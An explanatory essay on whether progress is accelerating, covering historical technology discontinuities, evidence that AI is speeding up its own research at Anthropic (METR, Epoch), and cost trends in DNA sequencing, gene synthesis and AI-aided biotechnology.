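To find out how common real breaks are, the research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for discontinuities in the history of technology. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook and Quora users, acquaintances and image searches for abrupt graphs. Discover reported that the group offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The team then chose measures it could find data for and ended up with 38 trends.

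The team expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units and was improving by two units a year, and five years later a new invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that had passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The team called a jump of more than 100 years "large", and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

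AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020) describes each event in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Nuclear weapons are probably the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

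The size of other jumps depends heavily on the measure or on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was about two thousand years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched the same year, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was linear or exponential. The sizes of earlier warships fit a hyperbolic curve better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Measuring a jump in years also makes it look enormous whenever the earlier trend was nearly flat, because the calculation divides the jump by the earlier rate of progress, which was close to zero.

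Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust jump. The team had picked trends that people already thought were abrupt, so this rate of about one in three doesn't apply to technologies in general. AI Impacts (2015) treats its results as at most a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are. Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 per trend, than in all other measures, which averaged 0.7. The only two AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

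The study is more useful for judging what tends to follow a jump. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump is some evidence that faster progress will follow, though there are exceptions, such as the nearly four thousand years after the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid in which nobody built anything taller.

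### Causes and predictions

A break is easier to believe, and to extrapolate, when its cause is known. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none had been able to fly far enough to cross non-stop. Once one could, the steady rise in aeroplane speed showed up as a sudden jump in the speed of crossing. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

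How long AI's faster progress lasts depends on its cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the speedup since 2024 came from models trained to reason step by step. If so, progress could slow again once researchers have got most of the gains from that method. A boost from more chips and staff would last only until the money ran short. If AI is speeding up AI research, the faster progress could outlast both. Some researchers have tried to measure this effect directly, as METR did when it estimated how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic.

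A claim is also more convincing if the person making it says in advance what would show it to be wrong. If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, the best AI model of September 2027 should score about 37. If it has gone back to doubling every 14 months, the score should be about 4. These forecasts differ enough that a single year of data will probably show which is right, provided the tasks stay the same. Epoch has compared rival curves on its capability index, and the economist William Nordhaus has listed patterns that should appear in economic statistics if explosive growth is approaching.

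### Mistakes on both sides

People who expect a break tend to count only the fields that have changed rapidly. AI, gene sequencing and solar panels show rapid change, while housebuilding, airliner speeds and classroom teaching show hardly any. Sceptics can just as easily count only the slow fields. It helps to decide which fields matter before looking up the figures, and to keep the disappointing ones in the comparison.

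Recent news also makes the present look exceptional. ITIF suggests that we remember new inventions more easily and that older ones come to seem less impressive. The 1960s produced the computer mouse and the audio cassette, and excitement about electronics helped cause a stock market boom and bust, but few people now think of the decade as a time of extraordinary invention. News is also a selection of the most surprising results, so the fair comparison for the six days of mathematical results that Bauschard collected is the best six days of an earlier year, not an ordinary week.

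The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real break because earlier claims failed. Sandberg and colleagues note that repeated forecasts of an imminent peak in world oil production have been fairly consistently wrong so far. That is a good reason to distrust the curves the forecasters fitted, but the amount of oil is still finite. Past predictions about AI deserve weight for similar reasons, but they can't replace evidence about what is happening now. In 1944, a thousand years of records contained no sign of an explosive thousands of times as strong as TNT. The relevant evidence was the discovery of nuclear fission a few years before.

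## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI could be improving faster than it used to without causing the speedup itself, because AI companies also hire more researchers, buy more chips and find better methods. Public test scores measure the pace fairly well, but a few companies hold most of the evidence about the cause, and outsiders had seen very little of it before November 2026.

Two public measures have long enough records to show a change of pace. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 150. The other is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes METR's original tasks as ranging from 66 small software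 steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

By this measure, progress has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But a model's horizon isn't how long it can safely be left alone. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

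METR can no longer reliably measure time horizons for the very best models, because it has almost run out of tasks that they fail. The problem already affected Opus 4.5, for which METR's upper estimate was over 20 hours, probably because there was too little data on long tasks. A much stronger model passes nearly every task, so models with horizons of two days and two weeks would get almost the same results. Longer tasks would help, but adding them is expensive because someone has to measure how long experts take to do them.

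### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits eight curves to each of four measures to test whether progress had sped up. The measures are ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

The mathematics tests differ greatly in difficulty. To put them on one scale, Epoch assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

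1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Each question gets its own difficulty, so Epoch can compare models that took different tests, provided the tests have enough models in common.

These are the eight curves, from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, with y as the score and t as the time in years:

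| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The pace never changed |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, then a new pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The data choose the bend | The pace may have changed once |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
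| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | The pace eventually rises by the same proportion each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | The score reaches infinity at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit the past very well and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. Epoch also reran the comparison with some data left out, to see which curves performed too similarly to the best one to be rejected.

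On three of the four measures, progress from 2023 onwards clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to step-by-step reasoning models and all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence for acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of curve.

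WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML tightly limits attempts and tools, unlike anything companies have trained models for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most changes in the trend. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

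The 2024 acceleration happened because people found a better method and because companies could at first increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly, since it started as a small part of their budgets. It therefore isn't evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power and can't keep growing faster than the total. A self-improvement loop would have to produce something more, such as another acceleration after 2024 that neither chips nor a new method could explain.

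### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence for another acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Its unusual weakness is that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw internal data on test scores, training methods, computing power, headcount and the use of AI agents. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they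 didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Without them, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and then returned to its old pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had offered ordinary explanations for such a jump. Anthropic had been behind on ECI and might have caught up, or it might have used far more computing power than usual, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. A one-off jump is less likely because the three later models continued the faster trend.

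METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and, as Brinsa explains, leaves out the choices METR made in the analysis, such as how to model the spread of task difficulty. Under other choices the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers rather than only Anthropic's, the estimate was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores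 are presumably misleading. The 1.9 estimate describes one company, and the industry as a whole may have sped up considerably less.

In an overall judgement that draws on the redacted evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* presents that range as if it were a confidence interval, but METR doesn't attach a probability to it.

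### How much of it is AI

Computing power is the obvious rival explanation for the faster progress. METR is confident that it can rule out one version of this explanation, in which progress sped up because Anthropic's training runs started growing faster. The runs have kept getting bigger, but at the same rate as before or slower, which can't easily explain why the pace of progress doubled.

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This figure is much less certain than the pace. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. The 80% is a judgement by people who saw a lot of relevant data, most of which nobody else can check.

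If the pace of Anthropic's research has doubled and AI's added help since October 2025 caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would be 1.2 times what it was. The added help therefore makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2), not twice as fast. AI's full effect is somewhat larger, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025.

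Staff report far bigger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but they can be consistent with the doubling. By the weak-link formula, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. Those experiments still have to wait for chips, and many will fail.

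METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which makes later progress look fast. It also says it may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. A German repost on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the same reasons.

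METR didn't expect this conclusion, which is one reason to take it seriously. The team thought diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power made a marked acceleration unlikely. thezvi adds that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. Evidence that changes people's minds is probably stronger than evidence that confirms what they believed, though readers still have to trust that these people interpreted it correctly.

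Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he says that publishing what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other companies how to go faster. The safety part of that argument is reasonable, since publishing the redacted evidence could speed up the whole industry if it shows which uses of AI help most. But the redactions also protect the company from criticism of its evidence, and an outsider can't tell which passages serve which purpose.

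### Anthropic's factor of two

Whether AI has doubled the speed of research also matters to Anthropic's safety rules. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. The company also said it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement.

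The private version of the report was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic, though it thought this more likely too high than too low, also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thinks the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR,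 went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that, by her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

A factor of two is a warning line that a company chose for itself, and the research doesn't change significantly when the factor goes from 1.97 to 2.03. "Not yet a factor of two" accurately summarized Anthropic's central estimate but still gave the public too calm an impression of it.

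### Counting code and asking staff

The other figures that laboratories publish are easier to obtain but much harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the actual gain. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and used standard economic models of how people divide their time between coding and other work. All of the models implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, because AI can easily produce long, repetitive code.

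Surveys produce lower estimates, which depend on how the questions are worded. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These figures can differ because some of the work done faster may have little value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt even these answers. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had earlier criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

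Anthropic also estimates that AI led 26% of its research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that Anthropic's chart of these ratings shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks and completing none autonomously. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning.

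### The evidence that the loop is weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about rapid progress, argued in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. His evidence includes OpenAI's data on how often its models complete real research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time were those that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the January–July average.

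Based on public test scores, Naam estimates that the best public models should manage benchmark tasks of 4 to 11 hours at the same success rate, or 16 to 44 times as long. Real research tasks are vaguer than benchmark tasks and depend more on what a team already knows, so he infers that AI is much further from doing research alone than its scores imply.

This is good evidence that AI can't yet run its own development, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up human researchers. METR was told that at Anthropic the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers, and a model that needs a correction every 20 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day. Models may also be improving even if their success rate stays flat, because people give them harder tasks as they get better. Naam acknowledges that the tasks on the two lists aren't the same. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if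 there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises him as also claiming that there was no sign yet of faster progress. He made that claim before METR published its estimate, and it now looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but, according to Noahpinion, they show that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fit an economic model of self-improvement to the data and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes explosive progress less likely.

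However, one would expect costs to rise whether or not progress is accelerating. Progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows faster than the cost of each improvement, so the question is how quickly that cost rises. Garicano and Imas's argument is stronger if much of the spending goes on chips for experiments. More efficient software supplies more AI researchers but not more chips, and the extra researchers won't discover much if they are all waiting for the same machines.

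The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is the most direct attempt to measure the feedback loop, and it implies a gain of about 0.6. But its inputs are rough, and the gain seems to be rising. If the true value of one of the three quantities they multiply is two thirds higher than their estimate, the gain is already at the threshold of 1, while an equal error in the other direction would put it far below.

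### Why a doubled rate is not yet a tipping point

A feedback gain of 0.5 doubles the rate of progress, but a loop with that gain is still well short of sustaining itself. Rearranging the feedback formula gives a gain of 1 − 1/S for a speed-up of S, so METR's figures and the sceptics' can be compared on one scale. METR didn't calculate a gain itself. The table assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration in each case and that the process has settled down.

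| Estimate | Speed-up from AI | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak | 1.1 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| METR, if Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the old one | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| METR, if it is twice the old one | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| METR, if it is three times the old one | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Tipping point | No limit | 1 |

By this arithmetic, METR's numbers are fairly similar to those of Cunningham and colleagues, even though some people read METR's report as proof of an approaching explosion and others cite Cunningham and colleagues against one. Naam's estimate is compatible with the bottom of METR's range but not the middle.

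The assumption that the process has settled may well be false, though, in which case the table understates the gain. Suppose that progress would run at a rate of 1 without the loop, and that the gains from each generation of models help only with the next. With a gain of 0.5, the rate rises to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.88, and levels off at 2. With a gain of 1.2, it rises to 2.2, then 3.6, then 5.4. A company that had recently reached a rate of about 2 could be near the end of the first path or at the beginning of the second, and it couldn't determine which from a single measurement.

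The gain can also change as AI takes over more of the research and the easy improvements run out. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. METR's failure to find a bottleneck in eleven weeks is some evidence that none is close, but the evidence would be stronger if other people could look for one too.

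### Proofs as evidence of pace

Mathematical results persuaded many people more than any index did. In the summer of 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, as Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* recounts. OpenAI then reported an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Its proof about how much computation it takes to multiply tables of numbers followed in October.

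In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at, because much of the work consists of trying a great many fairly simple ideas very persistently. If so, within a couple of years AI could go from being of little use in research to being far better than people, with little warning from data such as OpenAI's.

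Patel may be right that abilities can arrive suddenly, and if so, a flat trend in research tasks offers little reassurance. But experiments can take much longer to check than proofs. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, so a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from each failure. Many ideas for improving AI work in a small test and fail in a large one, and the large test may take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that models are quickly getting better at planning experiments, but they tested this on tasks that fit on a single chip.

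The proofs are even weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because there was no fixed list of open problems on which to compare models from 2024 and 2025. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but rarely say how many the models attempted or how much computing power they used. The difficulty of the problems is also hard to compare, since some had defeated experts for decades while others were open mainly because few people had worked on them. And a proof about fluids doesn't improve the next AI model, so even a dramatic acceleration in mathematics wouldn't show that the feedback loop in AI research had become stronger.

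The results rule out the claims that language models only repeat what is in their training data and that they cannot do original mathematics. To use such results to measure how fast models are improving, mathematicians could agree on several hundred open problems in advance, give each new model the same budget, and publish the failures along with the proofs.

### What would settle the question

The simplest test is to keep scoring Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. If the gain stays around 0.5, the next year should bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again by the end of that year, the year should bring nearly three. METR's present interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is almost wide enough to cover both, so one more year of AECI may not be enough to distinguish them without other measurements.

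Companies could publish the dates when new models become available to most of their staff, which would be useful evidence and wouldn't give away any methods. Brinsa points out that METR used the date of availability to most of Anthropic's staff to place unreleased models on the timeline. If AI is speeding up its own development, the time between these dates should shrink, or the improvement from one model to the next should grow, even when staff and chips grow no faster than before.

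A company could also measure AI's effect on its research directly, by randomly assigning some teams its newest model and others last year's. After a few months, it could compare how much each group had improved the efficiency of training. Staff would dislike the experiment, and it would slightly slow a company that is racing competitors. But it would separate the effect of AI from that of hiring and new methods, which neither benchmark trends nor Slack polls can do. The gain in speed depends on whether the help from AI is growing faster than the research is getting harder, which the company could test by repeating the experiment with each new model.

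OpenAI's record of real research tasks could serve the same purpose if the company kept the tasks fixed. If the tasks change with what researchers choose to delegate, progress can look flat when it isn't. On a fixed set, the 15-minute horizon should rise to hours and then days well before AI can do research without people. If it stays at 15 minutes through 2027, the case for a nearby tipping point will be much weaker.

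## Is biotechnology speeding up, from the laboratory to the patient?

Biotechnology has no overall score like AI's capability indices, so one has to measure the pace of each step from laboratory to patient. To make a new protein medicine, researchers read DNA to learn which genes matter in a disease, design a molecule, write the DNA that tells cells how to make it, and test the result in cells and animals. Companies then run trials in people, and regulators decide whether doctors may use it. Reading DNA is now hundreds of thousands of times cheaper than it was in 2001, but trials in people still take most of a decade.

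### Reading DNA

From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked what its laboratories spent on reading DNA. The table gives the cost of reading a million letters in the autumn of each year (May for 2022), as listed in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Year | Cost per million letters | Year | Cost per million letters |
|---|---|---|---|
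| 2001 | $5,292 | 2012 | $0.07 |
| 2002 | $3,414 | 2013 | $0.06 |
| 2003 | $2,231 | 2014 | $0.06 |
| 2004 | $1,029 | 2015 | $0.014 |
| 2005 | $767 | 2016 | $0.015 |
| 2006 | $582 | 2017 | $0.020 |
| 2007 | $397 | 2018 | $0.015 |
| 2008 | $3.81 | 2019 | $0.008 |
| 2009 | $0.78 | 2020 | $0.006 |
| 2010 | $0.32 | 2021 | $0.006 |
| 2011 | $0.09 | 2022 | $0.006 |

These costs include wages, overheads and a share of the price of the machines, but not the work of interpreting the DNA. To get the cost of sequencing a human genome, NHGRI multiplies the cost per letter by the genome's three billion letters and by the number of times a machine has to read each one, which is 30 for recent machines. At 0.6 cents per million letters, that comes to about $540.

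Until October 2007, the cost of sequencing DNA fell by about a third a year. Then laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once, and within a year the cost per letter fell 104-fold. The cost of a genome fell only 21-fold, because short fragments are harder to piece together and laboratories had to read each letter 30 times instead of 6. Both drops are enormous, but quoting the cost per letter makes the change look five times as large as quoting the cost per genome.

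The steep drop in the famous chart of sequencing costs came between October 2007 and October 2011, when the cost per letter fell about eightfold a year. From then until May 2022 it fell only about 1.3-fold a year, halving every two and a half to three years, which is slower than Moore's law. The cost barely moved from April 2012 to October 2014, from October 2015 to November 2018, or from November 2020 to May 2022, and these periods make up about seven of the last ten years of the record. During the first of them, the cost of a genome rose from $5,901 to $6,618 in six months, which Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* reported as the first increase since records began.

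The drops between the flat stretches came mainly from new machines. In 2015, for example, the cost fell by two thirds in three months when laboratories started using a system from Illumina, which by then dominated the market. Its dominance may help explain the flat stretches, since a company with few rivals has little reason to pass on its savings.

Prices have started to fall again since the official record ended. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Genomics gets faster, cheaper, and more accurate* (2024) reports that the institute, one of the world's largest sequencing centres, was paying about $500 per genome in 2022 and still paid about that much in early 2024. It hoped that a machine from a newer company, Ultima Genomics, would cut this to $100. UMGC, the University of Minnesota's genomics centre, now advertises $60 per genome on Ultima's latest model, but that covers only the chemicals.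 The $3,688 it charges outside customers for a full run is more comparable with NHGRI's figures. At the stated output, that is roughly $100 per genome, apparently excluding sample preparation. If that estimate is right, the cost has fallen about 1.5-fold a year since 2022, much as it did before 2007.

Progress in sequencing is more impressive when measured by work per person instead of price. By that measure, sequencing has recently improved much faster than Moore's law. Carlson (2025), in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, notes that an earlier Ultima machine can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs only about an hour of a technician's time to start each run.

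### Writing DNA

Progress in writing DNA has been slower. The analyst Rob Carlson, who began collecting prices in 2000 by telephoning laboratories, has the longest record. According to Carlson (2022), the price of a made-to-order gene fell from $4 per letter in 2003 to $0.39 in 2009 and $0.02 in 2017, an average fall of about 1.5-fold a year. The price of the short strands from which laboratories assemble genes fell only from $0.15 to $0.05 per letter over the same 14 years.

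Since then the price of genes seems to have stopped falling. McCarty puts it at about 10 cents per letter and says it has been flat or rising since 2020. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, lists gene fragments at 7 to 9 cents per letter. These prices may be for a different product than Carlson's figure of 2 cents, but they are hard to reconcile with continued exponential improvement.

Carlson's explanation is mostly economic. A better computer chip needs more transistors, so demand for transistors grows with demand for computing. But a company that has found the right gene needs only one copy, because cells can make the rest. Total spending on synthetic DNA therefore grew little in the decade before 2022, even though prices fell. Many suppliers sold below cost and went bankrupt, and the survivors may have to charge more. Others named the "Carlson curves" of falling DNA prices after him,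 but Carlson says there is no guarantee that prices will keep falling.

Better methods might restart progress. Machines can now print very large numbers of short DNA strands on a small surface, and Carlson reports claimed prices between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of a dollar per letter, though he finds them hard to verify. Joining short strands into long genes without mistakes is the expensive part. Some companies build DNA with enzymes, and one of them, Ansa Biotechnologies, now makes pieces 50,000 letters long. But *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes the past decade's improvement in commercial gene synthesis as modest.

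### The claim of tenfold improvement every year

In 2019 an investor wrote in Project Syndicate that biotechnology, "in cost-benefit terms, has been improving by a factor of ten every year." His evidence was that the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen from $3 billion in 2001 to about $1,000. That is a three-million-fold improvement over 18 years, which averages 2.3-fold a year rather than tenfold.

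Even 2.3 is too high, because the $3 billion was the budget for the whole Human Genome Project, which included inventing the methods and mapping the genome. NHGRI estimates that sequencing alone cost $95 million per genome in September 2001. The table compares the claim with the other records.

| Measure | Period | Average improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a genome, from the investor's own figures | 2001–2019 | 2.3-fold |
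| Cost of reading a letter, NHGRI | 2001–2022 | 1.9-fold |
| The same, after the big drop | 2011–2022 | 1.3-fold |
| Price of writing a gene, Carlson | 2003–2017 | 1.5-fold |

The cost of sequencing a genome did fall more than tenfold in a year around 2008, when the sequencing machines changed. "Cost-benefit terms" might also refer to something other than cost, but the article doesn't name another measure.

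### Designing proteins and genomes

AI has made the biggest difference to design. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, works partly by comparing a protein's sequence with versions of it in related species. If two parts that are far apart in the sequence tend to evolve together, they probably touch in the folded shape. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured.

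Knowing a protein's shape answers only the first of many questions about it. Stanford's review notes that it is still hard to predict the shapes of proteins that sit in cell membranes, which include many drug targets, and how proteins change shape as they work. Understanding how drugs and proteins interact may take a lot more data. Even from a perfect model of a protein, a company couldn't tell whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

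Genome language models apply the method behind chatbots to DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in trillions of letters of DNA from across the tree of life. A model that has learned which sequences are normal can flag a mutation as suspicious, even if no doctor has seen it before. Researchers have also used Evo models to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of these viruses worked when the researchers built them, but most of the designs failed. Each genome has only about 5,000 letters, compared with three billion in ours.

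Other models design medicines directly. In July 2025, the company behind Chai-2 reported that 16% of the antibodies the model designed from scratch stuck to their target. Traditional screening succeeds less than 1% of the time, so a team might now need to test dozens of candidates instead of thousands. But an antibody drug also has to be safe, last long enough in the body and affect the disease.

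These tools shift the bottleneck to testing. Even the simplest well-studied microbes have more than 70 genes whose function is unknown, so nobody can judge a new design on a computer alone. Researchers also have to make each design before they can test it. A protein of 1,000 building blocks needs a gene of 3,000 letters, which costs about $240 at Twist's prices. The DNA for 10,000 such designs, which a model can produce in an afternoon, would cost about $2.4 million.

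### A laboratory with an AI model in charge

If testing is the bottleneck, AI could help by running the tests too. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which operates automated laboratories, reported an experiment in which they used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make a protein. They made the protein in a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, software checked that the robots could carry them out, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 recipes and reduced the cost of the protein to $422 per gram, 40% below the best published result of $698.

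Here AI improved a tool that biologists use, and a language model managed the whole cycle from idea to result. But the team tested only one protein in one kind of mixture, and it was a fluorescent protein that laboratories often use because it is easy to make and measure. People still had to prepare the materials and improve the laboratory procedures. The 40% is relative to earlier published work, so we can't tell from it how much human experts, or an ordinary optimisation program, would have achieved with the same robots and 36,000 attempts.

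Even at the ordinary pace of improvement before 2007, sequencing costs fell by 40% about every 14 months. One gain of that size in protein production is useful, but a similar gain every few months would be a true acceleration.

The experiment suited this approach unusually well because each test took hours and produced a single number that a machine could read. The approach would be much less suited to research on ageing or tumour growth, where each test takes weeks or months.

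### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues coined the term "Eroom's law" (Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards) for the long decline in the productivity of drug research that Thorstad cites. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Chemistry, genetics and computing improved enormously over the same period, which is a strong reason not to judge medical progress by the speed of its tools.

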